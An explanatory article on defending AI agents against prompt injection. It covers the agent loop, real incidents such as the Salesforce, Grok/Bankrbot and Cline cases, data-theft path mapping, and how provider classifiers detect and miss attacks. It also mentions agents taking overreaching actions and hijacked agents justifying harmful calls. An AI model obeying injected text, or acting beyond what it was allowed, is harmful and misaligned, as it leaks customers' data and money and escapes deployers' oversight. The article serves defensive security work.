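# Defending AI agents against prompt injection without relying only on the model provider's classifier

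## What prompt injection is and how it reaches an agent's data

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker puts instructions that the software's operator did not authorise into text that the model will process. If the model follows them, the attacker gains some control over a system on which they may not have an account. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the name in September 2022, when most models could do little more than write text and a successful attack usually produced an embarrassing answer. Companies have since connected models to customer databases, mailboxes and the web, so the same weakness now puts private data at risk.

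A language model with such connections is called an agent. It carries out a task by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Four parties are involved. The provider, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, supplies the model. The deployer builds or runs an agent on that model and gives it access to data. The deployer's systems hold its customers' details. The attacker is anyone who can get the agent to read their text, and may be a customer or pose as one.

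OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a human customer-service worker, who acts for an employer but receives messages from outsiders who may be lying. Employers expect some of those lies to work, so they use ordinary software to cap the refunds a worker can give.

### The agent loop

The running example is an invented company whose support agent handles 10,000 tickets a day. The agent can look up any of 200,000 customer records, search the company's internal documents, open links and send replies.

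Work on a single ticket goes round a loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which covers OpenAI's coding agent, describe essentially the same cycle:

1. The deployer's software assembles a prompt from the company's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the request, here the ticket.
2. The software sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request that software run an action, such as looking up a record or sending an email.
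3. The deployer's code runs the action.
4. The code adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again.
5. The model returns another tool call or a final answer, and the cycle repeats until no tool calls remain.

Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own," so every record lookup and outgoing email in the example passes through code that the deployer wrote and can change. Tools that the provider runs on its own servers are an exception. With Anthropic's web search, for example, the model can search, read the results and search again before the deployer's application receives anything.

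Text also accumulates in the prompt as the loop repeats. In the agent that Bolin describes, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A sentence from a web page the agent read early on is still in the prompt many decisions later, alongside the company's own instructions, unless the software has condensed the history.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

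In direct prompt injection, the person talking to the agent types the unauthorised instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in content the agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a tool result. For example, a job applicant might hide instructions in a CV that a model will score. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that a third party carries out an indirect attack and that the victim is often the agent's user.

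A hostile support ticket resembles both direct and indirect injection. Its author is the person the agent is meant to help, but the agent reads the ticket as part of a queue the deployer has told it to process. That makes it indirect injection, while the same words in a live chat would be direct. For defence, this distinction matters less than who wrote the text. Both the ticket and the chat message are untrusted content, meaning any text or image that someone outside the deployer's control could have written or altered.

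A user who jailbreaks a model is trying to make it break the provider's rules, for instance by producing dangerous instructions that the provider trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection". By his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself, whereas prompt injection attacks an application and is possible only if the application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt. NIST, however, discusses jailbreaks under direct prompt injection.

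A model that refuses every jailbreak could still send a customer's address to a stranger. Looking up customer records and sending emails are part of the support agent's job, and no general rule against harmful content forbids either.

### From one ticket to another customer's record

Suppose an attacker sends the invented company a ticket that reads like a complaint but also contains instructions about another customer's account. The deployer's software puts the ticket into the prompt, as it does with every ticket. If the model treats those instructions as part of its task, it next outputs a tool call for the other customer's record. The agent has permission to read all 200,000 records, so the lookup tool returns this one to the prompt, and the model includes it in its reply to the attacker.

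Security engineers call this outcome exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it. An outbound channel is any route by which data can leave the agent's environment. Here the channel was the reply, but a web request could also have worked, because a link's address can carry data. None of this looks like a break-in, because the agent makes the same kinds of tool call thousands of times a day and only this combination of them was wrong.

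A very similar real case came to light in September 2026. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Zenity got hostile text into Salesforce customer records through a public web form, which companies use to collect enquiries from potential buyers. A Salesforce agent later read such a record during normal work. The attack reached company names and deal sizes, and could have reached anything else that the agent's query tool could fetch. The attacker never logged in, and no employee had to click on anything. A filter meant to stop data leaving through links had failed, and Salesforce finished repairing it on August 18. Zenity's researchers warn that any agent, not just Salesforce's, is exposed if it reads outsiders' records, can display links or images, and has access to sensitive data.

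Zenity had shown something similar a year earlier. Its researchers built a replica of a customer-service agent on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, connected it to a Salesforce test environment and got it to output complete customer records, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. Microsoft has confirmed that this particular injection no longer works.

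An agent can leak data without a sophisticated attack. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* describes how the security company's researchers asked their own booking agent for other people's reservations and received card details. It is debatable whether a plain question like that counts as injection. The fault lay in the lookup tool's permissions, which did not restrict results to the person in the conversation, so better detection of hostile text would not have fixed it.

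### Why the model does not enforce a boundary

A language model receives its instructions and data in one sequence of tokens (numbered fragments of text), whereas a conventional program receives them separately. The company's instructions, the ticket and the contents of a web page are all part of the sequence from which the model predicts what comes next. NIST traces indirect injection to this design, in which models "combine the data and instruction channels".

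Providers use special tags to divide the sequence into roles such as system, user and tool output, and train their models to give some roles more authority than others. The tags influence the model's output, but nothing guarantees that the output will follow this order of authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes role labels, delimiters and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

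Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside models to find out how much role tags matter. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to identify the tag around each passage. Because the text was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only from the tags' effects on that activity.

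They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, processed by OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b. The probe identified the model's written reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% when the tags were correct, 83% when there were no tags, and 85% when the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in tags that marked it as the user's words. The tags had almost no effect on the model's internal representation, which followed how the text sounded.

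Attacks also succeed more often when this confusion is greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that 2% succeeded in the group where the probe measured the least confusion, and 70% in the group where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but the probe measured the confusion before the model produced any output, so the measurement predicted the attack's success.

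Training still helps. In a separate test with 100 attacks on an agent summarising a web page, standard injections succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model but one. An unfamiliar kind of attack raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. Ye and colleagues attribute the increase to current models relying mainly on recognising attacks like those in their training, and much less on tracking where text came from.

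*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same mathematical space with no enforced separation between them. The proof does not rule out a low rate of successful attacks on these models, and it does not cover future architectures with separation built in.

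### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, a database attack that dates from the 1990s. Programs use the SQL language to send commands to a database. If a program pastes whatever a visitor types into a web form straight into a command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL that changes what the command does. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) places both attacks in a family that exploits a single channel carrying both control and data.

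Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program fixes the structure of the command first, then adds the visitor's input as a value that the database cannot interpret as a command. This means nobody has to recognise hostile input.

The fix for SQL injection depends on SQL's strict grammar, which lets the database's parser tell exactly where a command ends and a value begins. Ordinary language has no such marker. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), he wrote that many security professionals with a background in web applications assume the two problems are alike, and that this assumption can undermine their defences. He argues that there is no data or instruction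 inside a language model, "only ever 'next token'".

The analogy also breaks down in another way, which may be more awkward for a support agent. A name typed into a web form never needs to influence which command the database runs, but a ticket has to influence what the agent does, because customers write in to ask for things. An agent that ignored every instruction in a ticket would be useless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that a more realistic policy has to find the instructions inside the data and then decide which of them the agent should follow. A parser cannot make that decision because it requires judgement about meaning and authority.

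David C prefers a different comparison from computer security, the confused deputy, in which someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises companies to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

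He says there is "a good chance" that a full fix will never arrive. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* states more firmly that the separation has to come from outside the model. For a company deploying an agent today, both positions lead to much the same design, because no model can yet enforce that separation itself.

### Three families of defence

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, sorted 41 papers on defences by where each defence intervenes. Eighteen papers propose text-level defences, which work on the model's input or output, such as classifiers that look for injected instructions and ways of marking off untrusted text in the prompt. Seven propose model-level defences, which train the model to resist injection or watch its internal activity for signs of an attack. The remaining 16 propose execution-level defences,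 which leave the model unchanged and constrain what its tool calls can do. Some of these check whether a call fits the user's task, some track where data came from, and others keep the system's planner away from untrusted content.

A deployer can use only some of these families of defences. Training requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and providers of commercial models generally don't release them. Either the provider or the deployer can run a classifier. Execution-level defences belong mostly at step 3 of the loop, in the deployer's own code. A simple example is a policy check, which is ordinary code outside the model that allows or refuses a tool call by fixed rules. In the running example, a policy check could refuse to look up any record except that of the customer who filed the ticket.

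All 41 defences aim to keep an agent on its authorised task. Only 17 also aim to keep data confidential, and Wang and colleagues place 15 of those at the execution level. These counts reflect what researchers set out to protect and don't measure how well they succeeded. Still, a company mainly concerned with protecting 200,000 customer records will find most of the relevant research in execution-level defences, which it can build itself.

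## Mapping what an agent reads, what it can reach and where it can send data

Execution-level defences restrict tool calls, so a company has to decide which calls to restrict. Blocking every risky call would leave the support agent unable to do its job. The procedure below maps what the agent reads, what it can reach and where it can send data to find the combinations that need restricting. It requires an inventory of the agent's connections but no expertise in attack techniques.

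1. List every source of text that the agent reads, and mark those that someone outside the company could write or alter.
2. List every store of data that the agent's permissions can reach, whether or not its job requires them.
3. List every outbound channel, and every tool that changes something, such as one that issues refunds or resets passwords.
4. Mark each path that leads from an untrusted source to private data and out through a channel, and each path from an untrusted source to a harmful change.
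5. For each path, find one connection whose removal would break it.

### Willison's three conditions and Meta's Rule of Two

The procedure extends Willison's test for data theft from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the model obeys the hostile text.

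Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of flaw since 2023. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which data left. But a vendor can do that only for its own product, so a company that connects tools from several vendors can recreate the dangerous combination even if no vendor made a mistake. Sometimes one tool is enough. A connector for the code-hosting site GitHub, for example, could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

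Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's conditions and widens them. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state (alter something outside the conversation) or communicate externally.

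An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or another reliable check has to validate them. The limit applies per session because a new session starts without anything the agent read before.

Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents. A travel assistant reads the web and can access the user's private details, so a person confirms every booking and the assistant cannot visit web addresses it composed itself. A research assistant browses freely, but in an isolated browser with no logged-in accounts. An agent may swap one property for another partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then gain access to internal systems, but only after software has cut off its external communication.

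The main difference between the two tests is that Meta's covers harmful actions as well as leaks. In May 2026, an attacker used a post on X to manipulate two agents, xAI's Grok and a trading agent called Bankrbot, into transferring tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The theft didn't require any private data to leave, so Willison's test would have missed the risk, but Meta's would have caught it if the developer counted a wallet as a sensitive system. Bankrbot lacked a block on messages from Grok. Its developer said an earlier version had one, but the team lost it when they rewrote the software, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

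An agent that follows Meta's rule and has no access to private data can still do damage if it reads strangers' text and can change things. How much damage it can do depends on what the company chose to call sensitive. The diagram accompanying the rule, which Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes, is therefore too generous in labelling any two properties "Safe". Meta is more careful in its text, where it warns that a compliant design can still fail, for example when a user approves a warning without reading it, and says the rule does not cover lesser harms such as misinformation in an answer.

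Those lesser harms can be serious for a company with customers. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a trial attack in which their security company sent a bank customer €0.02 with hostile text in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant could reply with a personalised phishing message. The attack used the assistant's ordinary answers to the bank's own customer, a channel that a company applying either test could easily leave off its list.

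Both tests also apply to the agent as a whole, and the invented company's support agent has all three properties by design. Having people approve its 10,000 daily replies would take about 167 hours a day at one minute per reply. Mapping individual paths lets the company look for something easier to remove.

### Sources that are easy to miss

Most companies will think of tickets, emails and web pages, but they are more likely to overlook outside text stored in their own systems. For example, a payment description is part of the bank's records, but a stranger wrote it. The same goes for names, delivery notes and the web-form entries in the Salesforce case. Internal documents need the same scrutiny if contractors, partners or customers can edit them. The map should show who can write to each field or page, which is hard to tell from the system that stores it.

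Tools are another source, because the prompt includes a description of each tool and whoever writes that description can put text in front of the model. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) counts both the tools a model uses and its data as places where attackers can inject instructions. Tool results carry the same risk, even when the supplier is reputable.

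In December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning error messages with instructions for AI agents. The messages asked for the user's login name, the computer's public IP address and the agent's own operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). Alibaba Cloud described this as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. There is no evidence that any agent sent the information. The developer found that the connection had a valid security certificate, which confirmed who sent the messages but did not make the instructions safe to follow.

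Messages from other agents belong on the list too, as Bankrbot's developer once recognised. If an agent has read untrusted content, the deployer should treat its output as untrusted, because an attacker may have shaped it.

Stored memory is perhaps the easiest source to overlook. Many assistants save facts and preferences and load them into later conversations, so an attacker who gets an instruction into memory can influence later sessions, even when those contain no hostile text from outside. Microsoft (2026) found legitimate businesses trying this for marketing. Over 60 days, it identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies. Most of the prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking such a button opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The effectiveness of these attempts varied between assistants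 and over time.

A support agent with shared memory would carry text from one customer's ticket into the next customer's. Deleting the original ticket would not remove the saved copy. Case notes that the agent writes and later reads create the same problem, even if the company doesn't call them memory. The map should therefore show anything the agent can both write and read as a source as well as a store.

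### Stores and outbound channels

The list of stores should include everything the agent's permissions let it reach, even if its job doesn't require it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may open a system without establishing what the agent is authorised to do there. The invented support agent usually needs one customer record per ticket, but its credential gives it access to 200,000. Its document search may cover price negotiations and staff files as well as product manuals.

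Outbound channels are harder to list completely. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image, and any link the agent shows to a user who might click it. A comment on a public ticket could also carry data out, since the attacker can read it.

The name of an administrator's setting can be misleading. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes how the security company used indirect injection to extract tickets and internal documents from Atlassian's Rovo agent, despite organisation-level controls on web search. A company that based its map on the settings page would have missed that route. It is safer to check what the software behind each tool can send and to whom.

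### The support agent's map

The invented agent has three kinds of source (tickets, web pages and internal documents), two stores (customer records and internal documents) and two channels (replies and web requests). That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible paths for data theft, not counting harmful changes. The table groups the important paths by what would block them. The last two rows cover features the company is considering but has not added.

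| Where hostile text enters | What it reaches | How the harm happens | Single removal that breaks the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's ticket | Another customer's record | Reply to the attacker | Access to any record except that of the customer who filed the ticket |
| Attacker's ticket | Confidential internal documents | Reply to the attacker | Access to documents that the company would not show a customer |
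| Attacker's ticket | Customer records or internal documents | Web request when the agent opens a link | The agent's ability to open links |
| Web page or internal document that the attacker wrote or edited | Record of an honest customer whose ticket the agent is handling | Web request when the agent opens a link | The agent's ability to open links |
| Internal document that the attacker edited | Record of an honest customer | Link or image in the reply, which sends data from the customer's device | Links and images in replies |
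| Internal document that the attacker edited | An honest customer | False or fraudulent advice in the reply; no data need leave | Documents that outsiders can edit |
| Attacker's ticket, saved to shared memory | Records of later customers | Web request during a later ticket | Memory shared between customers |
| Attacker's ticket | Refund tool | Payment to the attacker; no data need leave | The refund tool |

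Restricting record lookups breaks the path in the top row, but only if the software takes the customer's identity from a verified sign-in. If the agent infers the identity from the ticket's text, an attacker can impersonate another customer in the ticket. The restriction also doesn't protect an honest customer whose ticket leads the agent to a poisoned document, because the agent is supposed to have that customer's record.

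Removing the agent's ability to open links breaks more paths at once, because a link is both a source and a channel. Opening one brings in untrusted content and sends out a web request. Without this ability, the agent can no longer check a page that a customer mentions, but many support teams could do without that.

The table doesn't include removing the tickets, because reading them is the agent's job. If the company made every removal for the existing features, the agent would still have all three of Meta's properties: it would read strangers' text, see private data and send replies. But a customer who hijacked it could obtain only their own record and documents that the company was willing to share. Meta allows for designs like this. It accepts a reliable check in place of human approval, and it advises developers to look for the point where they can interrupt the chain from input to data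 to action.

### Observed attempts and confirmed harm

Evidence from real attacks could help a company decide which paths to close first, but most of it concerns attempts rather than successful attacks. In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, published a study of hostile instructions it had detected on live web pages. The most common aim was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6% of detections), while 14.2% of detections involved instructions to destroy data. In one of the dozen cases that Unit 42 describes individually, the attacker sought sensitive information through text in the footer of a personal website.

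Unit 42's data are evidence that attackers are attempting indirect injection, which is weaker than its conclusion that they are "actively" weaponising it. The team rated severity by what each instruction was meant to make an agent do, so a "critical" rating does not mean that an agent complied. In its most prominent case, a scam page contained hidden text meant to get an automated advertising reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a deployed system of that kind.

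Google's April 2026 assessment was less alarming. Its researchers searched a public web archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. They looked for known attack patterns, then used an AI classifier and finally human review. They found few attempts at data theft, most of them unsophisticated, but malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive omits most social media and, because it covers only public pages, doesn't include support tickets or private email, the channels that matter most to the invented company.

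Criminals have started to build tools for those channels. In the summer of 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described products that generate emails, PDFs, web pages and calendar invitations containing hidden instructions. They were on sale in closed forums from about $150 a month. In one example, the invitation entered the victim's calendar without the victim accepting it, so an agent that summarised the day's meetings could read it. Proofpoint, which sells email security, calls these techniques experimental and says most reporting still comes from researchers, not from attacks in progress.

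Confirmed victims are much rarer. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (May 2026) reported only a handful. In the Bankrbot theft, which is among the clearest cases, the attacker took money.

The closest parallel to a support agent is the agent that developers of the AI coding tool Cline used to sort public bug reports. On February 9, 2026, a researcher disclosed that hostile text in a report could start a chain of attacks leading to the project's publishing credentials. Eight days later, someone exploited the same flaw to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, according to Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that the intruder used a compromised publishing token and that the altered version was available for about eight hours. That version installed another, legitimate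 program on users' machines. The bug-sorting agent did not need a path to the publishing credentials, and a map of its permissions might have exposed the one it had.

In May 2026, attackers also used Meta's support assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts by asking it to add their own email addresses to them. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the Obama White House account was among those briefly defaced. The assistant made the changes without verifying identity, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Although a plain request was enough, as in Tenable's test, the path still belongs on a map because it connects a stranger's message to a tool that can change any account.

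These cases are too few to estimate how often a support agent will leak customer data, and successful thefts may go unnoticed. A company therefore has little basis for ranking its paths by likelihood and is better off starting with those that reach the most records or money.

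## What a model provider's protection consists of

A model provider may already guard some of the risky paths a company has mapped in its agent. Providers work at four points, listed here in the order hostile text reaches them. They train the model to resist injected instructions, scan incoming tool results for signs of an attack, respond when a scan finds something, and check the model's tool calls before software runs them. A company that writes its own agent usually gets less of this protection than someone who uses the provider's finished products.

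Anthropic is the main example here because it has published the most detail about these layers. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the tests and safeguards for a model released under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is generally available and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is offered to vetted customers.

### Training the model to resist

Anthropic trains its models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward as a model attempts tasks. According to *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, Anthropic hides injections in simulated web content and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when they look authoritative or urgent. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to a library that informs the training of later models, according to its *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

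Every deployer gets the benefit of this training with the model, but the deployer's own code affects how well it works. Anthropic's developer guide *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* explains that the company trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions inside tool results. It therefore tells developers to deliver outside text only in tool results, never in the system prompt or the user's turn.

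The invented company's software puts each ticket straight into the prompt as the request. If it followed Anthropic's advice, a tool would return the ticket instead, labeled with its source. The guide also recommends encoding outside text as JSON, a data format with strict rules about where each value begins and ends. According to the guide, this makes it "unambiguous that this is data, not a directive". That is true for a parser but not for the model, since Anthropic warns developers that Claude will sometimes follow commands in content even when they conflict with the developer's instructions.

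### How a classifier is built

The next layers depend on classifiers. A provider-side classifier is a model the provider runs to score content or actions for signs of injection, and it can flag or block them. To build one, engineers collect examples, label each as an attack or harmless, and train a model to score attacks higher. They then choose a threshold, and the classifier flags anything that scores above it.

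A lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false positives, in which the classifier flags harmless content or legitimate actions as attacks. A higher threshold has the opposite effect. To reduce both missed attacks and false positives, engineers need better examples, a stronger model or more relevant information for the classifier.

A classifier can itself be a language model. Anthropic, for example, uses prompted or specially trained versions of Claude to detect violations of its usage policy. It calls its injection detectors "probes", a word researchers usually reserve for classifiers that read a model's internal activity, like the one Ye and colleagues trained. The system card's section on prompt injection says these probes inspect tool results, but it doesn't explain how they work or give their threshold or false positive rate.

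Anthropic has published more about a different classifier, which checks tool calls in Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. In the first, a model instructed to err towards blocking gives a one-word verdict. If it flags the call, the second stage examines the same material with written reasoning, and the call goes ahead unless this stage flags it too.

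| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 5.7% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false positives but roughly tripled the share of data leaks that got through. Some increase was unavoidable, because the second stage can release calls that the first stage flagged but cannot catch any that the first stage missed.

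An overreaching action is one where the agent went beyond what its user wanted, with no attacker involved. There were only 52 of these, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Neither set of dangerous actions measures how well the classifier detects injected text. Anthropic has also since changed the model that the classifier runs on.

Attacks are also rare, so most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its error rates are low. Suppose a detector with a 0.4% false positive rate and a 5.7% miss rate screened the support company's 10,000 daily tickets, ten of which were hostile. It would probably catch nine of the ten and flag about 40 harmless tickets, so about four in five alarms would be false. With the first stage's false positive rate, it would flag around 850 harmless tickets a day.

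Better information can help with this trade-off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, since uploading a file may be routine in one repository and a leak in another. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks, to which Anthropic had never had access. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks in this set that the old one would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one would have caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

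### Scanning tool results and responding to a detection

Anthropic says it runs injection probes in "many" of its products. In Claude Code, the probes scan file contents, web pages, command output and responses from external tools before this content enters the prompt. In the browser, Anthropic's classifiers also check for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons or menus.

A detection doesn't necessarily stop the attack. When a probe in Claude Code flags a tool result, it adds a warning to the prompt telling the model to treat the content as suspect and do only what the user asked. The hostile text still reaches the model, and because the warning is also only text in the prompt, it makes the model less likely to follow the hostile instructions but can't guarantee that it won't.

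Another response is to ask the user. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a tool with which Claude operates a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Classifiers scan what the tool returns, and if they find a likely injection, they steer the model to ask the user to confirm the instruction. Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't suit every application, particularly those with no person involved, and lets developers opt out by contacting its support team. Asking for confirmation would work badly for the support agent, because the only person in the conversation may be the attacker, who would confirm the instruction.

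Blocking is the strictest response. Anthropic suggests that developers who do their own screening of tool results return an error or a stripped summary in place of suspicious content. This keeps the original text away from the model, but every false positive then affects a real customer. In the example above, the agent would fail to properly read tickets from about 40 people a day.

Fable 5.1 also has a fallback that Anthropic designed for dangers other than prompt injection. If a classifier detects a request related to cyberattacks or biology, it can hand the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 for cyberattacks or Claude Opus 5 for biology. The injection probes don't trigger this fallback, but it can change which model has to resist an injection.

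In one coding test with a strong automated attacker, about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 were handed over to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were in those requests, and none succeeded in the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is much more resistant, because the cyber classifier determined which requests were handed over, and those may have contained the more dangerous attacks. On a separate benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks succeeded at almost the same low rate whichever model answered.

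Even so, when a company chooses a model for its resistance to injection, a different model may answer some of its requests. This would probably happen less often with the support agent than with a coding agent. On Gray Swan's benchmark, roughly half of the coding runs fell back to Opus 4.8, compared with under 10% of runs that used other tools. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

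### Checking tool calls before they run

In Claude Code's manual mode, the software asks the user to approve most edits, commands and network requests. Auto mode hands most of those decisions to the two-stage classifier. Anthropic's guide to permission modes sets out the order of decisions, which has a few exceptions:

1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or an administrator has set to allow a call, refuse it or ask first.
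2. It allows read-only actions and edits inside the project folder without further review.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most commands and calls to external services.
4. If the classifier blocks a call, the model receives a reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

If nobody is present to ask, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. Claude Code also blocks an action when Anthropic's server was supposed to review it but returned no verdict.

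The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most tool calls. Anthropic withholds tool results so that hostile text on a web page cannot influence the classifier directly. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations, because a hijacked agent might persuasively justify a harmful action. In Anthropic's tests, a version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

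By default, the classifier blocks sensitive data from being sent to destinations outside a trusted list, which administrators can extend. An injection has to get past the probe on the way in and then produce a tool call that the classifier allows. The two layers check different inputs, so an injection disguised well enough to get past one won't necessarily get past the other.

This design works for a coding agent because the user is normally on the company's side, but a support agent's user may be the attacker. If the ticket arrives as a user message, the classifier will tend to treat the attacker's request as authorisation. If it arrives as a tool result, the classifier won't receive it, so it can't tell whether the requested record belongs to the ticket's author. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation in Claude Code, where the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in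 a query result or made it up. A policy check tied to the customer's sign-in remains a better way to confirm that the record belongs to the customer.

### Coverage by product and interface

A developer can build on Claude in several ways. With the basic programming interface, Anthropic provides the model and the developer writes the agent loop. The Agent SDK supplies the machinery of Claude Code. With Managed Agents, Anthropic hosts the agent. The table shows how Anthropic's protections differ between its own products and these interfaces.

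| Protection | Anthropic's own products | Developer's default | What the developer must switch on or build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to resist injection | Included in the model | Included in the model | Nothing, but outside text should arrive as tool results |
| Scan of incoming tool results | Claude Code, Claude in Chrome, Claude Cowork and others; full list undocumented | On for the computer use tool; an automatic scan for a developer's own tools is undocumented | The developer's own screening for other tools |
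| Classifier on tool calls | On by default in interactive Claude Code sessions; Claude in Chrome also checks every action | Basic interface: undocumented. Agent SDK: off. Managed Agents: off when Pluto Security examined it | Auto mode in the Agent SDK; the "auto" policy in Managed Agents |
| Fallback to an older model | On for Fable 5.1's cyber and biology classifiers | Undocumented in the system card's section on injection | Undocumented in the same section |

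With no mode set, the Agent SDK blocks any call that needs approval unless the developer's rules or code approve it. By contrast, Pluto Security found that Managed Agents, while in beta, started with all eight built-in tools enabled, no approval step and unrestricted network access.

Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three settings for tools in Managed Agents: run the tool automatically, always ask for approval, or let Anthropic's server evaluate each call. The settings don't apply to custom tools, because those run in the developer's own application. If the invented company wrote the support agent's record lookup as a custom tool, none of these settings would check it.

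Coverage can also depend on the seller, the model and the software version. Anthropic's *Availability by model provider* shows that Claude Code customers on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry can use auto mode only with certain newer models. With any other model, sessions on those platforms start in manual mode.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and Google

Microsoft offers a detector called Prompt Shields through Azure AI Content Safety, its filtering service for developers. It checks users' prompts and supplied documents separately, which roughly matches the distinction between direct and indirect injection. Like Anthropic's probes, it scans for hostile text and cannot determine whether a customer is entitled to a particular record.

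The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, summarises measures from several providers in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI trains its models to give some roles in the prompt more authority than others, an ordering it calls an instruction hierarchy. The Forum cites Google's defences for Gemini as an example of both reinforcement learning and classifiers.

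OpenAI also stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed, a control that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If an attacker gets an agent to put customer data into a new address, the agent can't automatically open it. This blocks one way of sending data out but doesn't stop the agent from revealing data in an ordinary reply. For tool calls, OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a permission mode called Auto-review, which Anthropic treats as the counterpart of auto mode.

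The Forum's brief doesn't compare defaults across products, and measures that share a label such as "classifier" can differ greatly. Before relying on one of these measures, a company should find out whether it covers the interface and tools the company uses, what happens after a detection, and whether someone has to switch it on.

### Who answers for a leak

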